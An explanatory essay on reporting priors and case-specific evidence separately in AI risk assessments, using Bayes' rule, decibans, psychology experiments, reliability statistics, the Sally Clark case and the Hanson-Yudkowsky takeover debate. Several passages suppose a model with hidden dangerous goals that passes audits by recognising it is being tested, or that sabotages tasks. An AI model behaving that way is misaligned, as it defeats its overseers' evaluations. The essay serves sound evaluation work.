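# Separating Base Rates from Case-Specific Evidence in AI Risk Assessments

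## Base rates, evidence and why a safety judgment may need to show both

A safety judgment about an AI system is an estimate of how likely the system is to cause a specified harm, or to have a property that would lead to harm. Developers make such judgments before they release a model, and outside evaluators and government bodies make them too. The overseer is whoever uses the judgment to decide whether to deploy, restrict or investigate the system.

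An evaluator can base the estimate on the record of similar systems and on case-specific evidence, meaning observations of this particular system, such as test results, audits and logs of its behaviour. (A developer's tests and audits for harmful goals or tendencies are called an alignment assessment.) If the evaluator combines the two into a single figure, the overseer cannot tell from that figure how much each contributed.

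### Two evaluators, one number

Suppose two evaluators each put a 2% chance on the claim that a new model has dangerous goals.

The first evaluator has no informative tests. This evaluator looks at earlier models with similar training, estimates that about 2 in 100 of them had dangerous goals, and stops there. The group of comparable cases is the reference class, and the frequency within it is the base rate. The prior is the probability an evaluator assigns to a claim before considering evidence about the particular case. Priors often come from base rates, but an evaluator could also get one from a theoretical argument about how training affects a model's goals.

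The second evaluator starts at 20%, perhaps from a different reference class. Evaluators can easily pick different classes because, as Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class one picks. But the second evaluator also has an audit of the model, which found no problems.

How much a clean audit should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If 8% of models with dangerous goals would pass the audit, and 98% of harmless models would, the ratio for the claim that a model has dangerous goals is 8/98, or 1/12.25. Evidence is diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1, and it should change nobody's mind when the ratio is exactly 1.

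Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes it in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1:4. Multiplying by 1/12.25 gives odds of 1:49, or a 2% chance. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have dangerous goals, and 16 of those pass. The other 800 are harmless, and 784 of those pass. So 800 models pass in total, and 16 of them, or 2%, are dangerous.

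It is easy to confuse the 8% chance that a dangerous model passes with the 2% chance that a model that has passed is dangerous. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) traces this kind of confusion to failing to divide by how often the evidence occurs (here, 800 times in 1,000).

Now suppose the audit proves invalid, perhaps because the model could tell it was being tested. A model with dangerous goals would then have been as likely to pass as a harmless one, so the likelihood ratio becomes 1.

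| | Prior | With the clean audit | After the audit proves invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 2% | 2% (did not use it) | 2% |
| Second evaluator | 20% | 2% | 20% |

The two judgments were identical on paper, and one of them was a single discovery away from a tenfold jump.

A prior-evidence split is a report that states separately what the prior and the case-specific evidence contribute. It is meant for decisions where the overseer can still check something, attach a condition or change course later. If the overseer must decide once, immediately, with no chance to learn more or reverse the decision, the source of the 2% makes no difference. Given the second evaluator's split, an overseer has good reason to pay for a check of the audit, make approval lapse if the audit fails, and require a fresh audit for the next version of the model. Given the first evaluator's split, the money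 is better spent on checking whether the earlier models resemble this one, or on commissioning a test where none exists.

Partial doubt also matters. If the overseer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the audit was the worthless kind, which passes 98% of models whatever their goals, then a dangerous model would pass 17% of the time. The likelihood ratio would weaken to about 1/5.8, and the second evaluator's figure would rise from 2% to a little over 4%, while the first evaluator's would stay the same.

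The agreement between two evaluators who both report 2% can also be misleading. Here, their starting estimates differ by a factor of ten, and only the second has used the audit. If the first evaluator came to trust the audit too, their estimate would fall to about 0.17%.

### Outside view and inside view

Psychologists call judging from a reference class "the outside view" and judging from the details of the case "the inside view". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

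The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he assembled a team in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members estimated how long the rest would take, and the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, gave an estimate much like everyone else's. Moments later, Kahneman asked Fox how similar teams had fared. According to the course notes *The outside view*, Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The curriculum took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

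One anecdote proves little about forecasting in general, but this one is useful here because Fox already knew the base rate when he gave a forecast that left it out. Nobody could have told this from the forecast, so Kahneman had to ask him to find out.

### Too little weight on the prior

Laboratory work gives firmer evidence that people combine the two sources badly. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave participants short personality sketches of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told 85 participants that the sketches were drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

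Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a sketch about a man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, but it should be the same for both groups, so it cancels when one compares their odds. The second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the first group's. A sketch that gets 50% from the first group should therefore get about 84% from the second, but the average answers were 50% and 55%.

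This error, giving the prior too little weight, is called base-rate neglect. The participants did understand the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one sketch, of a man called Dick, was deliberately uninformative. It described him as thirty years old, married, able and well liked by colleagues, which had no bearing on whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. The median answer in both groups was 50%, so participants neglected the base rate when given a worthless description, even though they used it when given none.

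The second evaluator should go back to 20% once the audit proves invalid, but Dick's case is a reason to doubt that a person would. The parallel is loose, since Kahneman and Tversky's participants were never given good evidence that was later discredited. Another study in the same paper comes somewhat closer. Participants ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely a described student was to be in each. Kahneman and Tversky told some of them that predictions from such descriptions were right about 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (0.56 on average, against 0.70), but its rankings came no nearer to the base rates, so it relied on the descriptions as heavily as the first group did.

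Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, reran the engineers-and-lawyers problem to test whether base-rate neglect depends on how participants picture the random draw. Reviewing this line of work, Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, report that neglect shrinks considerably when participants watch the draw or make it themselves. They also object that the problem has no Bayesian solution, because the sketches have no defined diagnostic value. The objection is sound for any single answer but has less force against a comparison between two groups, where the unknown value cancels out.

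An experiment by Ferreira and colleagues closely resembles a split between prior and evidence. Eighty students in Lisbon first estimated what percentage of engineers, and what percentage of lawyers, would fit a description. They then saw the base rates and judged the case with their two estimates in front of them. The researchers set the base rates separately for each student so that the correct answer was 25%, 50% or 75%. The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60% respectively. That looks much better than the 1973 results, though individual answers still missed by about 20 percentage points on average. Because every student made the estimates first, the experiment can't show whether doing so improved their answers.

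*On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) adds that almost all the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from problems with extreme values. This weakens the claim that neglect is universal, but it is less reassuring for AI safety, where the property being assessed may well have a low base rate.

### Too little weight on the evidence

Psychologists had found the opposite error first. Edwards (1965) describes one version of their experiment in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report for the US Air Force. Some bookbags held mostly red poker chips and others mostly blue, in proportions of 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew twenty chips one at a time, putting each one back. After each draw, the participant estimated the probability that the bag was mostly red.

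Here the likelihood ratio is known exactly. With 70–30 bags, each red chip multiplies the odds on "mostly red" by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so only the surplus of one colour over the other counts:

likelihood ratio = (7/3)^(red chips − blue chips)

Starting from even odds, a surplus of four red chips gives odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. A surplus of nine raises the probability above 99.9%. When Bayes' rule gave more than 99.9%, participants answered between 80% and 90%.

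This is conservatism, which means revising in the right direction but too little. The study had only five participants, all male undergraduates, but four were very consistent. Their answers fitted a simple model in which a person raises the likelihood ratio to some power below one before using it. One participant's answers for the 70–30 bags would have been correct for bags somewhere between 51–49 and 55–45. In a follow-up with fifteen students, those who answered in odds were less conservative than those who answered in probabilities, though still far from Bayes' rule.

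In *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards later estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He attributed this mainly to people combining items of evidence badly after reading each one correctly. The 1965 report, written decades before AI audits, had already recommended dividing the judgment so that human experts would assess only how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, and a machine would do the multiplying.

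Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, depends on the strength of the evidence. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less of it when each observation carried less information, and Edwards found that people revise their beliefs too much when the evidence is nearly worthless. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report both errors across laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. If the pattern carries over to audits, people will infer too much from weak audits and too little from strong ones.

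The same person can show both base-rate neglect (underweighting the prior) and conservatism (underweighting the evidence), although the two sound contradictory. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research as showing that people tend to do both, with much variation between individuals and situations.

The two errors can also be hard to tell apart from the final answer alone. The second evaluator, for example, should move from 20% to 2%. Someone who ignores the prior and starts from even odds ends at odds of 1:12.25, or 7.5%. Someone who keeps the prior but uses only the square root of the audit's likelihood ratio ends at 1:14, or 6.7%. An overseer who sees an answer of about 7% cannot tell which mistake produced it, and the two mistakes need different remedies. Shavit makes a related point about conservatism,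 which is that when a judge's answer moves too little, this does not by itself show whether the judge overweighted the prior or underweighted the evidence.

### Three separate questions

Whether evaluators should report both the base rate and the case-specific evidence depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

The two evaluators' judgments split exactly into a base rate and case-specific evidence, because each evaluator had one prior and at most one audit, with a known likelihood ratio. The two parts add up on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Real evaluators' judgments may not split this way, because the evaluators may never have held a well-defined prior. Even well-defined priors can differ in resilience, which is how little they move when new evidence arrives.

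What a judge says a judgment rests on (stated reliance) can differ from what experiments show it rests on (measured reliance), so a judge's report of the split between base rates and case-specific evidence may be wrong. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's studies, graduate students in psychology predicted a student's field from a personality sketch based on projective tests, which infer character from responses to ambiguous material. Asked afterwards, they guessed that such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time. Yet their predictions had followed the sketch almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between how well a field fitted the sketch and how likely they thought it. Their low opinion of the tests did not reflect how they had reasoned. An AI model's account of its own judgment could mislead in the same way.

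A company risk report that sets out prior expectations and test results separately succeeds only if its readers make better decisions than they would have made with the 2% figure alone. An overseer might ignore or misread an accurate breakdown, or trust the final number more merely because the report shows how it was derived.

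## The mathematics of separating a prior from evidence

In odds form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, calls the last term the weight of evidence. Good learned to use it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing proposed measuring it in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them. One deciban multiplies them by about 5/4, which Good considers about the smallest change that people can perceive.

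In decibans, the two evaluators who both put a 2% chance on dangerous goals look like this:

| | Prior | Clean audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator (no audit) | −16.9 | 0 | −16.9, or 2% |
| Second evaluator (20% prior) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −16.9, or 2% |

Reporting how many percentage points each part moved the judgment can make equally strong evidence look unequal. Suppose an evaluator starts at 50% and the model passes two independent audits, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/10. The probability falls to 9.1% after the first audit and 1.0% after the second, so the first gets credit for 41 points and the second for 8. Running them in the other order would swap the credit. In decibans, each contributes −10. Good shows that the weight of evidence must be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in any unit, if three conditions hold: the weight depends only on how probable the evidence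 is under each hypothesis, the final probability depends only on that weight and the initial probability, and successive weights add up.

Good also reports Turing's result that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, which is a useful check on any claimed ratio. For example, the second evaluator's audit passes 8% of models with dangerous goals and 98% of harmless ones. A harmless model has a 98% chance of passing, which gives a ratio of 0.08/0.98 for "dangerous", and a 2% chance of failing, which gives a ratio of 0.92/0.02, or 46. Weighted by those chances, the ratios average 0.08 + 0.92 = 1. A pass is therefore evidence that a model is harmless only if a failure would have been evidence that it is dangerous. An evaluator who would have explained away a failure, treating its ratio as 1, must also give a pass a ratio of 1.

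### Why "70% prior" has no fixed meaning

If the prior contributes −7 decibans and the evidence −3, one might call the judgment "70% prior". The same calculation gives 36% for the second evaluator's judgment.

Dividing each part by the total to find its share of the judgment doesn't work when the prior and the evidence have opposite signs. Suppose an evaluator starts with odds of 1:100 that a model has dangerous goals, then finds suspicious transcripts that are 50 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The total is −20 + 16.99 = −3.01 decibans, which is odds of 1:2, or a probability of 33%. The prior's share is then 664% and the evidence's share is −564%. If the transcripts were 100 times as probable from a dangerous model, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

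Ignoring the signs gives shares that look more sensible, 54% for the prior and 46% for the evidence. But an evaluator with the same prior and an equally strong *reassuring* audit would report the same shares, even though their probability of dangerous goals would be 0.02%.

Even when the signs agree, the percentage shares depend on the choice of zero point. Log-odds are zero at a 50% chance, which is a strange neutral point for a rare property. If the overseer thinks of 10% as normal for new models, then the second evaluator's prior of 20% raises concern by 3.5 decibans. The prior's contribution has changed sign and now opposes the audit's, which is still −10.9. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the two signed amounts without the shares.

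### How many observations a prior is worth

The log-odds of a prior do not show how firmly the evaluator holds it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees one head in two tosses should put the chance of heads at 50%, and so should someone who sees twenty in forty. One more head moves the first person to 60% but the second only to about 51%, so the second person's belief is more resilient.

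For failure rates, the usual way to write this down is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) represents a belief about as strong as one would get from a failures and b successes. It predicts a failure rate of a/(a + b), and it is worth a + b observations. After k failures in n new trials the estimate becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

which is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed rate, with weights in the proportion a + b to n.

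A Beta(1, 999) prior expects one failure in 1,000 and is worth 1,000 observations. After 1,000 clean trials the estimate is 1/2,000, halfway between the prior's 1/1,000 and the observed rate of zero, so prior and data weigh equally. Other priors with the same starting estimate behave very differently:

| Prior | Starting estimate | Worth in observations | After 1,000 clean trials | If the first trial fails instead |
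|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Beta(100, 99,900) | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 990 |

Enough data will shrink the absolute gap between estimates from different priors to almost nothing, but if there are no failures, the ratio between them can stay large. The estimate is then a/(a + b + n), which for a long test is close to a/n, so it stays roughly proportional to a however long the test runs. After a million clean trials, the weakest prior in the table gives 1 in 100 million and the strongest gives 1 in 11,000. Three evaluators who began with the same estimate would end up as much as 9,000-fold apart.

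This is a reason to do a prior sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other plausible priors and reporting how much the answer changes. For failure rates, the analysis has to vary the prior's resilience as well as its starting estimate. The analysis is simpler for a yes-or-no claim. Given the second evaluator's audit, a prior of 5% would become 0.4%, and a prior of 50% would become 7.5%. Those two answers are as far apart on the log-odds scale as the priors were, because everyone who accepts the audit moves by the same −10.9 decibans.

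An outsider can also measure resilience by supplying new observations and seeing how far the judgment moves, without asking for a resilience estimate. Li and colleagues do this with language models. If a is the share of the old belief that remains after m new observations, and S is the share contributed by the new ones, the old belief carries as much weight as m × a/S observations.

### When testing cannot support the claim

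Resilience matters most when someone wants to claim that failures are very rare, because feasible tests then weigh little beside the prior.

Suppose a system has passed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This "rule of three" requires no prior, but it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of 3 in 1,000, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million such trials.

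Some safety requirements are far stricter than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether anyone could show, before a civil aircraft enters service, that its software will cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even this requirement allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in one critical system across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

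They describe belief about the hourly failure rate with a gamma distribution, which works much like the Beta but counts hours instead of trials. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b again describe the prior. For an observer who brings almost no prior belief this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), which means even odds that the software will run for as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years.

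A strong prior can close the gap, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours, sees no failure, and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, and it already gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. The test raises that chance to 50%, a shift of about 0.7 decibans, which is less than the smallest weight of evidence Good thought a person could perceive. Priors with larger a that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%.

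Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that the record of similar products can supply a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier view of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

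Readers drew conclusions from this argument that its authors had not intended. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the main message but denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect about it. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main weakness was whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognise a failure. AI evaluations that use automated graders have the same weakness.

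They also wanted more attention to the probability of perfection, the chance that a system contains no relevant fault. It is useful in conservative Bayesian inference, which they both helped develop as part of a group at City, University of London. Few assessors can honestly specify a complete prior distribution, with its a and b. With the conservative method, an assessor specifies something more modest, such as one probability, and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

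Say an assessor will commit only to a probability θ that the system never fails, and wants to claim that its failure rate is no higher than p*. The least favourable assumption is that, if the system is imperfect, its failure rate is just above p*, because that is the kind of unacceptable system most likely to survive testing. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is then at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n)

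An assessor can treat a dangerous goal as a fault of this kind. The second evaluator gave the model an 80% chance of having no dangerous goals. Assume that a model without them would never sabotage a task, and that the evaluator wants to show a sabotage rate of at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. A thousand clean tasks raise the guaranteed confidence from 80% to 91.6%, and 3,000 raise it to 98.8%. If the target is one in a million, a thousand clean tasks raise it only to 80.02%. An assessor who starts with θ = 0 gets no guaranteed confidence, however long the test runs. The conservative method therefore still needs a prior, but it makes the assessor state the part of the prior that the claim depends on.

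None of these calculations accounts for a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and running more trials would not expose such a model.

Another approach is to change the design so that no single component has to be so reliable. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates a system's true failure probability, which nobody is likely to know, from the probability an assessor can justify from the evidence. For certain architectures, the assessor can calculate the justified probability with simple arithmetic. If a complex main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its very simple backup is imperfect, then the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.

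### Where the background ends

So far, the prior has included everything known before the test. In practice, evaluators choose which information to count as background and which to count as evidence, and that choice can completely change how much each contributes to the final probability without changing the probability itself.

The Sally Clark case illustrates this. An English jury convicted Clark of murdering her two baby sons, and an appeal court later quashed the conviction. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, set out two analyses of the case by the statistician Philip Dawid, using round figures for illustration. Suppose that two babies die of unexplained natural causes in 1 family in 850,000, and that 1 mother in 1.7 million kills two of her babies.

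One can compare "she killed them" with "she did not" and treat the deaths as evidence. The deaths are certain if she killed them and have a probability of 1 in 850,000 if she did not, so the likelihood ratio is 850,000. The prior odds are about 1 to 1.7 million, so the posterior odds are 1:2, a probability of 33.3%. One can also take the deaths as given and compare "they died because she killed them" with "they died naturally". The prior odds are then 1:2, and the deaths have a likelihood ratio of 1 because both hypotheses already include them, so the probability is again 33.3%. In decibans, the first calculation is −62.3 + 59.3 and the second is −3.0 + 0.

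An expert could truthfully report that the evidence against the defendant was overwhelming or that it had no weight, depending on what went into the prior. Mackor and Prakken suspect that putting the rarity of both explanations in the prior misleads people less, since someone who hears only "850,000" may think it nearly proves guilt. They did not test this on readers.

An AI evaluator can also choose what to include in the prior and what to count as evidence. One evaluator might start from all large language models and count the details of this model's training as evidence. Another might start from models trained in this way, which leaves no training details to count as evidence. Good raises the same point about trials, where the accused could be treated as a random person in the world or as a random resident of the village where the crime took place. Good suggests also judging the final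 odds directly, splitting the evidence in more than one way, and checking that the results agree.

The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the boundary between prior and evidence. Mackor and Prakken discuss a Dutch couple prosecuted after 56 car-park collisions in 74 months. A forensic expert reported a likelihood ratio above one million, but did not disclose that one hypothesis assumed 56 deliberate collisions and so had a tiny prior probability. The two hypotheses also left out other explanations, so the ratio could not give a probability of guilt, even when combined with prior odds. In an AI risk assessment, a ratio comparing "this model is hiding harmful goals" with "this model is fully aligned" also leaves out possibilities. A model could have harmful habits without hiding anything, and until the evaluator assigns that possibility a probability, the ratio cannot be converted into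 a probability that the model is hiding harmful goals.

### Overlapping evidence

Weights of evidence can simply be added only when the items are independent, both among models for which the claim is true and among models for which it is false. The forum essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of a medical test. A sick patient who gets a false negative is more likely than other sick patients to get another from the same kind of test, so repeating the test adds less evidence than the first result did.

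Suppose the second evaluator runs the same audit twice and the model passes both times. If the evaluator treats the results as independent, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 0.17%. But suppose 90% of the dangerous models that passed once would pass again, and 99% of the harmless models that passed once would too. The second pass then contributes only −0.4 decibans, and the probability is 1.8%, about ten times the figure under independence.

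The total is still well defined in such a case, but each audit's share of it is not, because whichever result the evaluator counts first accounts for most of the 11.3 decibans. The sound way to report overlapping tests is as one block, or in a stated order with each ratio conditional on the results before it.

The prior and the evidence can also overlap. If the first evaluator came to trust the clean audit, lowering the estimate from 2% to 0.17% would be right only if the 2% is the rate among all the earlier models, whether or not they would have passed such an audit. If it is the rate among only those that had passed the same audit, the base rate already includes the audit's effect, and the estimate should stay at 2%.

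### The base rate inside the test

An audit's likelihood ratio depends on how often the audit catches bad models. Evaluators usually estimate that rate from a set of other models that are known or built to be bad. So the "case-specific" evidence depends on a reference class of its own.

Suppose the prior probability that a model is bad is 10%, and the model passes an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit catches 90% of bad models, then out of 1,000 models, 10 bad ones pass along with 900 good ones, so the probability that a model that passed is bad is about 1.1%. If the audit catches only 20%, 80 bad ones pass, and that probability is about 8.2%. The prior and the test result are the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence is −10 decibans in the first and about −1 in the second.

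Testing only a few bad models adds uncertainty. If developers planted harmful goals in ten models and the audit caught all ten, taking that record at face value would bring the probability down to zero. The (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula instead gives an expected catch rate of 11/12, which leaves a probability of about 0.9%. Testing more planted goals cannot settle whether they are as easy to find as goals that arise by accident in training, which is again a question about which cases are comparable.

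### Can any theory of probability avoid the reference class?

Hájek argues that giving up on frequencies does not avoid the reference-class problem, because versions of every main interpretation of probability have their own form of it. The problem is explicit for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Classical probabilities come from counting equally possible cases, so they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Logical probabilities vary with the evidence one conditions on. Propensities, which are physical tendencies of a set-up to produce an outcome, vary with how one describes the set-up.

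Subjectivists treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. If they allow any consistent set of beliefs, they seem to avoid the reference class problem, but Hájek objects that such a theory gives no reason to let those beliefs guide decisions. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they must still choose which frequencies to use. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) argues similarly that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief must still choose what to base it on.

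Hájek's partial reply treats every probability as conditional. On this view, "2% given models with similar training" and "20% given models of similar ability" do not contradict each other, and there is no single correct probability to discover. This removes the puzzle about what probabilities are, but Hájek concedes that it leaves the practical problem of which one to act on.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, tackles the practical problem. Suppose a case belongs to two classes with known rates r₁ and r₂, and nobody knows the rate where they overlap. Thorn argues that one can still reach a reasonable estimate:

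r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

Thorn's formula combines rates of 60% and 40% into 50%, which seems right, but it combines 2% and 20% into 0.5%, which is lower than either. This happens because the formula adds the two log-odds, so a rate of 50% has no effect and any lower rate reduces the estimated probability of danger. If 10% of all models had dangerous goals, membership of the 20% class should raise that estimate. Bayes' rule would then give 4.4%, assuming that membership of the two classes is independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones. The formula is therefore risky for rare properties whenever the evaluator knows something about the rate in the wider population.

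Another reply is that predictions made in large numbers can be checked. If two hospitals use different reference classes to predict patients' outcomes, they can compare their predictions with what happened to the patients on whom they disagreed. This works well for hospitals but poorly for frontier AI, because few new models appear each year and people still dispute which past cases AI resembles.

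An overseer often needs to know only whether the choice of reference class would change the decision, not which class is correct. If every defensible class gives a risk estimate below the threshold for deployment, the dispute can wait. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the decision depends on the choice of class, and the overseer can spend money on resolving that question before paying for another audit.

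### What a usable split must state

An evaluator has to state the claim and its alternatives, what the prior already includes, where the prior's number comes from and how many cases stand behind it. For the evidence, the overseer needs the probability of the result both if the claim is true and if it is false, the source of those two figures, and any overlap with the prior or between tests. The evaluator should also give the answers that other reasonable priors would produce. With invented sample sizes, the second evaluator's report could read:

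A model has passed one audit, and the claim to assess is that it has dangerous goals. The alternative is that it has none. The prior is 20% (−6.0 decibans) because 10 of 50 earlier models with similar training had dangerous goals, a count that did not use this audit. The audit passed 4 of 50 models with planted goals and 49 of 50 without, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/12.25 (−10.9 decibans). Combining this with the prior gives a 2% probability that the model has dangerous goals. With a prior of 5% the probability would be 0.4%, and with a prior of 50% it would be 7.5%. If the audit is invalid, the probability stays at 20%.

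Some evaluators will have no basis for the "4 of 50", but they can still report a range. If the audit's true weight could be anything from 0 to −10.9 decibans, the probability of dangerous goals ranges from 20% down to 2%, and an overseer who needs it below 5% does not yet have grounds to approve the model.

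## Arguments over which past cases AI risk should be compared with

An evaluator can take a prior for a new model from earlier models, but there is no similar source for the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because nothing closely comparable has happened before. People therefore disagree about which other events to use, such as economic revolutions, the origin of life or the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, and about whether any of them is similar enough to be useful. These arguments cannot measure the risk, but readers can use them to check whether a forecast follows from the cases its author cites.

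### Growth spurts or the origin of life

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI that improves itself could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. In the collected posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson gives a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI will go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he understands Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

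Hanson compares the arrival of such an AI with perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives Hanson's growth figures. The human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extends the series and expects another jump, to an economy that doubles every week to a month.

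That forecast is itself startling, so the dispute is more about who would gain from fast change than about whether it could happen. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement, Hanson argues that the last three jumps spread their gains more and more equally and came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. A takeover by one project would break that pattern. Hanson's cautionary example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but these tools never made the team radically productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later.

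Yudkowsky prefers to compare self-improving AI with the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the preceding nine billion years resembled it, so an observer who extended past trends would not have predicted it. Only someone who worked out the consequences of copying with occasional errors could have predicted life, and Yudkowsky doubts that he would have done so. For events this new, he recommends reasoning about causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions.

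Yudkowsky also offers a useful test for whether to trust a base rate, which is whether the past cases resemble the next one as closely as they resemble one another. Students who plan to finish their essays ten days early keep finishing one day early, and because the next essay is much like the earlier ones, their record is a good basis for predicting when they will finish it. Farming, industry and self-improving AI do not meet this condition. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of jumps would not continue roughly as before. Even if three jumps had fitted a pattern perfectly, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula would leave a 1 in 5 chance that the next one would not. Hanson calls the result a "useful if weak data-driven prior", which seems fair.

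Yet a break in Hanson's series would not establish Yudkowsky's forecast, because most ways of breaking it do not involve one AI taking over. When Yudkowsky does name a reference class, he groups AI with two earlier changes in how optimisation works, the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He picked both with hindsight, and we can't tell from a list of successes how often candidates succeed. Hanson does supply a denominator. He says that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, and that growth rates have jumped only three times. If "dozens" means 60, the base rate for a jump is 5%, which does not account for whether a single project would keep the gains.

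Yudkowsky calls the habit of trading comparisons between AI and past cases "reference class tennis". One blogger compared AI with prophecies of a new world, which have allegedly never come true. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged in their reference class.

Separating the prior from the evidence would have shortened this argument. Chances of 1% and 10% are odds of 1:99 and 1:9, which differ by a factor of 11. Hanson and Yudkowsky could have shared a 1% prior and disagreed about whether an AI's ability to redesign itself is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Or they could have agreed about that ability and started from different reference classes. Instead, Yudkowsky uses self-redesign to choose the reference class, which makes it part of the prior, while Hanson treats it as one more piece of evidence to weigh against the historical record. Statisticians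 could similarly treat the deaths in the Sally Clark case as part of either the prior or the evidence.

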